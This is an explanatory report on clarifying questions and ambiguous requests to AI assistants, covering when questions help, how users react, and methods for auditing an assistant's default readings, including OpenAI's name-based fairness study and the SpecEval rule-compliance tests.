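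In a comparison of 330 pairs of readings, both readings gave nearly the same answer in 215 pairs, or 65 percent. How often the choice of reading mattered depended heavily on the type of ambiguity. Choosing between a broad and a narrow definition of a mutation mattered in 79 of 82 pairs, while choosing which tissue samples to include mattered in only 19 of 124.

CLARA asks when the two answers differ by more than 10 percent in relative terms or by more than 5 percentage points. It also asks when it can't identify which detail the question leaves open. In a test of 120 questions, it asked about all 60 ambiguities that mattered and 13 of the 60 that didn't. A version that used a different method to identify the ambiguity asked 12 fewer questions in total but missed one ambiguity that mattered. On these figures, CLARA is better if a miss is more than 12 times as bad as asking a question, though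 one miss is too little evidence to compare the two reliably.

An assistant can use the same check whenever it can work out the answer under each reading. The check is harder to apply to a request for a Valentine's card, because two drafts will always differ and only the user can say whether the difference matters.

People run out of patience with questions. M R and colleagues let participants answer up to 15 questions per picture and offered a bonus for good results, but the median was three. That is a reason to ask the most valuable question first, since an assistant can't count on a long series of questions to make up for a poor one at the start.

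### Questions with the wrong options

A question's options can leave out what the user meant. "Do you file in the US or the UK?" has no correct answer for someone who files in Canada. Open questions reduce this risk. After training, M R and colleagues' assistant seemed to ask fewer yes-or-no questions, and people's replies contained less hedging and speculation. When an assistant does offer a short list of options, it can add "or something else?" so that people can give an answer that isn't listed.

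A clarifying question helps only if the model uses the reply. Baan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions reworded to specify one reading. It answered 68.7 percent correctly for that reading, but 74.2 percent of its answers were correct for at least one reading of the original question. So about one answer in 18 was correct only for a reading that the rewording had ruled out. The researchers suggest that models may be so biased toward a familiar reading that the clarification has no effect, or may lack the facts to answer for any other reading.

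### Users who can't say what they want

Asking works best when the user knows what she wants but has left it out. Participants in M R and colleagues' study knew what they wanted because they had the target picture in front of them, but they still omitted details that the assistant's questions brought out. This is good evidence for asking about unstated wishes, but we can't infer from it how well questions work for someone who hasn't decided what she wants.

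When a user hasn't decided something, such as the tone of the Valentine's card, drafts may work better than questions. M R and colleagues describe an image system called APPO, in which people pick the pictures they prefer and the software infers how to change the request. APPO's developers acknowledge that it works poorly if the original request leaves out something essential, such as the main object in the picture. An assistant could therefore ask who the card is for, then show drafts to settle the tone.

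### Confident guesses and careless checking

Su and Cardie suspect that models leave uncertainty unstated because raters reward replies that look helpful. But people may judge questions more favorably once they have seen the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. Half answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation immediately. Those who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood.

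They also checked the recommendations less. Each person received three, and two of these broke a requirement still visible on the screen. One user needed a lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether she wanted to install it herself, respected her answer, and then recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | Answered questions first | No questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |
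| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 52% | 39% |

Some of the extra acceptance was justified. The assistant tailored its recommendations to people's answers, while the other group got options chosen at random and so had more reason to ask for changes. But the people it questioned pointed out only 23 percent of the mistakes close to what it had asked about, compared with 37 percent of the mistakes in the part it hadn't asked about. Being asked about something seems to have made them more confident that the assistant had got it right.

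Judging whole conversations would therefore give a model more credit for asking questions, but it could also reward the model for making people feel understood when its answer is wrong. Training needs a separate check of accuracy, and both Berant and colleagues and M R and colleagues build one into their rewards.

An assistant can ask a question and also state its assumption. Suppose someone asks when her paper tax return is due, and the assistant asks which country she files in. She says the UK, and it replies "31 January", which is the deadline for online returns. Paper returns are due on 31 October. Because the assistant asked about her situation, she may not think to check its answer. If it had replied "31 January, for a UK return filed online", she could have seen that it had the right country but the wrong filing method.

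## How can a default reading be audited?

An audit of a default reading compares what an assistant assumed with what its users meant. Anyone can find out what the assistant assumed by sending it vague requests and recording the answers. Finding out what users meant is harder, because the company that runs the assistant holds most of the evidence.

### Choosing the requests

The auditor first needs a list of vague requests. A developer can sample them from its logs, so that common requests count for more than rare ones. Outsiders can use public collections of real chats, such as WildChat, or write their own requests. Wang and Suresh drew topics from legal-help datasets and documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then turned each into a short phrase. They warn that these phrases aren't a representative sample of people's questions, so their results don't show how often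 real users get the wrong country's rules.

Next, the auditor removes cues such as country names, government agencies and local terms from the request, and uses an account with no memory or location. This reveals the default, which should be judged by what people mean when they leave such cues out. Many British users write "Self Assessment", which makes their meaning clear, so the auditor should survey only people who sent the vague version.

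An auditor should try several wordings of a request, because a small change can affect how the assistant reads it, and should send each wording many times. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of the two readings depended on which of two names the user had. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the mix became the same for both names.

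### Finding out what users meant

Corrections are the easiest evidence to collect, but they miss everyone who accepts a wrong answer. Suppose an assistant tells all 1,000 people in the tax example "15 April", which is wrong for 400 of them. If half of the 400 notice and half of those write back, the log contains 100 corrections, and the misreading rate appears to be 10 percent instead of 40. People often accept a mistake silently even when it is easy to check, as Zheng and colleagues found with recommendations that broke a requirement still on the screen.

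An auditor can find some of the missing cases in later messages. Someone who next asks how to pay HMRC probably meant the British deadline, whether or not she noticed the mistake. But many people ask nothing further, and those who leave in frustration may be the ones the assistant misread.

A survey avoids both problems if the company picks users at random and asks what they meant before they see an answer. The simplest version replaces the answer with a clarifying question in, say, 1 percent of chats. The user's reply gives the auditor her data and helps the user get the right date.

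Surveys have their own bias if some groups reply more often than others. If 60 percent of the people making a request are American, and 80 percent of the Americans answer the survey but only half of everyone else does, Americans will make up 71 percent of the replies. The auditor can partly correct for this by giving more weight to replies from regions with low response rates.

### Calculating the misreading rate

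The auditor then labels each answer with the reading or readings it serves. For a group g, the misreading rate is

m(g) = Σ p(r | g) × (1 − a(r)),

where the sum covers every reading r, p(r | g) is the share of the group who mean r, and a(r) is the share of the assistant's answers that would serve someone who means r. A list serves everyone whose reading is on it, and a clarifying question serves everyone if they can answer it.

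Suppose an auditor sends the tax question 100 times. The assistant gives only the American date 70 times, lists the American, British, Canadian and Australian dates 20 times, and asks for the country 10 times.

| Files in | Users | Misreading rate | Users misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 600 | 0% | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 150 | 70% | 105 |
| Canada | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Australia | 100 | 70% | 70 |
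| Elsewhere | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 29% | 290 |

The overall rate is 29 percent, but the rate in the worst-served group is 90 percent. For a single request, though, people who mean something unusual can be expected to do worst. The auditor learns more by following the same users over many requests, or by comparing groups defined independently of the request, such as older people or people writing in a second language. This can show whether the assistant keeps misreading the same people. If she has no information about groups, she can still calculate the average loss among the worst-served tenth of users, as VRisk does.

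### Checking a population default

If the company uses a population default, the auditor compares it with her estimate of how often users intend each reading. She checks whether another reading would do less harm on average, and whether the assistant should have asked instead. A small survey is often enough. If 60 percent of 200 randomly chosen users mean the American deadline, the true share is probably between 53 and 67 percent, far below the 90 percent needed to justify guessing when a misreading is ten times as bad as a question. If the share were close to 90 percent, she would need a larger survey.

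### Testing personalization with paired prompts

To test personalization, an auditor can send two versions of a conversation that differ in only one cue, such as ending the tax question with "cheers" instead of "thanks". In the invented figures used earlier, "cheers" raises the probability that someone means the British deadline from 15 to only 29 percent, so an assistant that switches to the British date because of that word is overreacting. The auditor can also check that the assistant doesn't ignore stronger cues, such as a mention of HMRC.

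Yan and colleagues used this design to study film recommendations. They wrote 50 scenarios and, for each one, produced conversations that covered the same topics in the same order. Some versions contained cues to the user's race, gender or age, some stated the trait outright, and others contained neutral details. The researchers measured how much the plots of the recommended films changed and how many of the films were associated with the group. Both measures are useful because recommendations can change a lot without becoming more stereotyped.

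Cues also need testing together, because adding their separate effects can overestimate the combined effect. When a conversation contained cues to two traits, the recommendations changed 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the two separate changes.

In a second test, the user states a fact that contradicts the cue. For example, a user who writes with British spelling might say that she files her taxes in Ohio. An answer that gives only the British deadline is then wrong, so the auditor doesn't need to know how common British spelling is among Americans. Studies of stereotyped inference have found that some models give such cues too much weight.

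### Scoring questions by group

An assistant can ask when it didn't need to or fail to ask when it should have. Suppose it asks for the user's country only when a message contains British spelling, and otherwise gives the American date. It asks needlessly when the American date would have been right, and misses a question when it gives the wrong date without asking. The table uses the same invented spelling frequencies as before.

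| Files in | Users | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 600 | 24 (4%) | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 150 | 0 | 60 (40%) |
| Canada | 100 | 0 | 60 (60%) |
| Australia | 100 | 0 | 40 (40%) |
| Elsewhere | 50 | 0 | 30 (60%) |

The assistant asks 234 questions, and only 24 of them, about one in ten, are needless. The auditor also finds that it failed to ask 190 of the 400 people who needed a question. Those 190 people all file outside the United States. A company that tracked only complaints about annoying questions would hear from the 24 Americans who were asked needlessly, and might make the assistant ask even less.

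These scores use hindsight. The assistant couldn't have known which of the people with British spelling were American, so a question that turned out to be needless wasn't necessarily a bad decision. The totals are still useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, as long as the auditor decides how much each kind of mistake counts.

### How many users does an audit need?

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a difference between a misreading rate of 10 percent in one group and 20 percent in another. The number of users she needs from each group is about

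n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196.

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which would wrongly report a difference one time in 20 if the groups were the same. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which is its chance of detecting the difference if it exists. In practice, she should plan for about 200 users per group.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. Telling a rate of 10 percent from 15 percent takes about 680 users per group, and telling 10 percent from 12 percent takes about 3,800. Studying a small group also means contacting many people outside it. If a group makes up 5 percent of users, the auditor needs replies from about 4,000 randomly chosen users to include 200 of its members. If only one person in four replies, she has to contact 16,000.

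The 200 requests must come from 200 different people. Twenty requests from each of ten users would also make 200, but if the assistant misreads the same people every time, the auditor has learned about only ten people.

An auditor who looks for the worst-served group can also mistake chance for a real difference between groups. Suppose an assistant misreads exactly 10 percent of the users in every group, and the auditor tests 50 users from each of 20 groups. The highest measured rate will typically be about 18 percent by chance. The auditor can avoid a false alarm by using half of the data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its rate.

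### OpenAI's study of names

OpenAI has run an early audit of this kind on a much larger scale. Eloundou and colleagues studied first-person fairness, their term for fairness toward the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research looked at fairness toward people an AI system judges, such as job applicants. The team tested whether ChatGPT responds differently to the same request when the user has a different name.

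The study used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers wrote up to January 2024, covering 66 common tasks such as writing a story or a résumé. The researchers replayed the first message of each chat with invented names, which they supplied through custom instructions or memory. They chose names that people associate with men or women and with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. GPT-4o then compared the responses from six OpenAI models.

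A chatbot's answers to the same request vary, so when an auditor compares an answer given to a woman with one given to a man, some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. Suppose the chatbot reads "ECE" as education half the time and as engineering half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education projects and the man engineering ones, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, so the score in this case is zero. An auditor comparing readings of vague requests could do the same.

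They found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. On randomly chosen prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 1 in 1,000. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2 percent when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, wrote stories. The other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. Stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions. They were also 3 to 12 times as common in the models before reinforcement learning, so in this case that training reduced a bias.

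The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86, compared with 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. A low rate of stereotypes for Hispanic users could therefore mean that GPT-4o missed some.

The study doesn't show whether ChatGPT understood what people meant, because it covered only the first response and didn't involve asking the users. As noted in the paper, swapping names also leaves out differences in how groups write and what they ask about. For vague requests, those differences could matter more than names, which ChatGPT knew in only about 15 percent of chats at the time.

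### What followed

OpenAI has kept a smaller version of the test. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, a document describing tests of a new model, OpenAI reports results on more than 600 prompts in which users give their name and then make a request, such as asking for a fairy tale. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes the same test.

The newer test compares only male and female names, so it can't detect changes in racial bias. It still uses GPT-4o as the judge. OpenAI chose prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias, and divides the score by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. That adjustment may be wrong for newer models, which could show bias on different prompts.

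### Testing models against their makers' rules

An outsider who doesn't know what users meant can still check whether an assistant follows its developer's published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each of 118 rules, and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) judged whether the responses complied. Producing and judging the responses cost less than $100.

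The main test measures how often a company's model follows the company's own rules, as judged by a model from the same company. Anthropic's model complied 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Google, since its rules came from a 2022 paper about an experimental chatbot called Sparrow. The prompts were meant to be difficult, so these figures don't measure how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

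One of the rules is OpenAI's guidance on clarifying questions, from the April 2025 *Model Spec*. Ahmed and colleagues print it in full with OpenAI's examples. In one, a user asks for some Python code to be translated into JavaScript, with nothing but code in the reply. The assistant should assume a common environment rather than ask where the code will run, and state that assumption in a code comment so that the reply still follows the user's instruction.

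This rule is hard to score with a yes or no because a judge needs to know how serious a mistake would be and what people usually mean by the request, and the rule doesn't specify either. The rules that Ahmed and colleagues analyze in detail are about refusals and preventing imminent harm, not clarifying questions.

Even a precise score for this rule would rest on only 20 prompts. If a model complied on 16 of them, its true rate could easily be between about 60 and 95 percent. Compliance also wouldn't show that the default suited users, because a model can follow a rule that has bad results.

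OpenAI measured GPT-5's objectivity on 500 prompts using criteria based on its own rules, the *Model Spec*, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. The same approach could work for vague requests if OpenAI first decided which ones call for a clarifying question.

### When the judge shares the default

An AI judge might mark "15 April" as correct because it also treats the user as American by default. Wang and Suresh had people label every response partly to avoid this problem. A judge from another company doesn't reliably solve it, since both American and Chinese models leaned toward American rules in English. In the name study, judges from Meta and Anthropic didn't agree with people much better than GPT-4o did.

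It helps to ask which country's deadline an answer gives, rather than whether the answer is good. The auditor can then compare that label with what the user said she meant. Eloundou and colleagues found that when they told GPT-4o which response had gone to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, even after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced these false alarms.

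AI judges can also favor their own responses. Ahmed and colleagues found a slight bias of this kind in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that two judges' scores for the same model could differ by more than 9 percentage points. Human labels can be unreliable too. Three people who checked 60 responses agreed little more often than chance would predict, partly because most responses complied, which makes chance agreement high. An auditor should have several people label a sample and report how often they disagree.

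### Using sensitive data to find gaps

To compare misreading rates between ethnic or religious groups, an auditor needs to know who belongs to them. The GDPR prohibits processing data about ethnicity, religion, health, political opinions and sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Guessing a real user's ethnicity from her surname doesn't avoid the rule, because the EU's highest court decided in 2022 that it can also cover data that reveals these traits indirectly.

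Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when it is strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't work, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data, delete it afterward and not pass it to anyone else. A general chat assistant doesn't usually count as high-risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models, so whether a chatbot developer can use sensitive data this way depends on whether, and in what form, that proposal became law.

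Much of an audit doesn't need sensitive data. Country of residence, language, age and gender aren't among the GDPR's special categories, although they are still personal data and the company needs a legal basis for using them. Paired prompts can use invented people, as the name study did. For comparisons that do need sensitive data, a company could recruit volunteers who agree to state their ethnicity or religion and explain what they meant by their requests. Volunteers may differ from other users, but 200 from each group could reveal a large gap between groups.

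### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can already measure what an assistant assumes when it has no context, but only the developer has the information needed to judge whether that assumption suits the assistant's users.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Whose meanings count, and how bad it considers a misreading compared with a question | Whether the assistant follows the company's own policy |
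| A sample of vague requests and how common each one is | Whether the audit covers what people actually ask |
| The share of users who mean each reading, by country and language, with the survey's date, method and response rate | Whether the default is the most common or least costly reading |
| The instructions and user details that its app adds to a request | Whether they get the same answers when they repeat the test |
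| Rates of misreadings, needless questions and missed questions for each group, with the number of people tested | Whether an independent survey finds similar gaps |

Parts of such an audit are already feasible. Eloundou and colleagues couldn't release the private chats behind their results, but they published the text that OpenAI used to give its models a user's custom instructions. With this text, other researchers could test invented profiles through OpenAI's developer interface. A company could also rewrite sample requests to remove personal details and group together countries with very few users.

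Outsiders could test the company's figures. If the company reported that 5 percent of Canadian users get another country's tax rules, a consumer group could ask 200 Canadians to send the assistant their own tax questions, and then check the answers. Finding 40 answers that used another country's rules, rather than the expected 10, would be strong evidence that the published figure was wrong or out of date.
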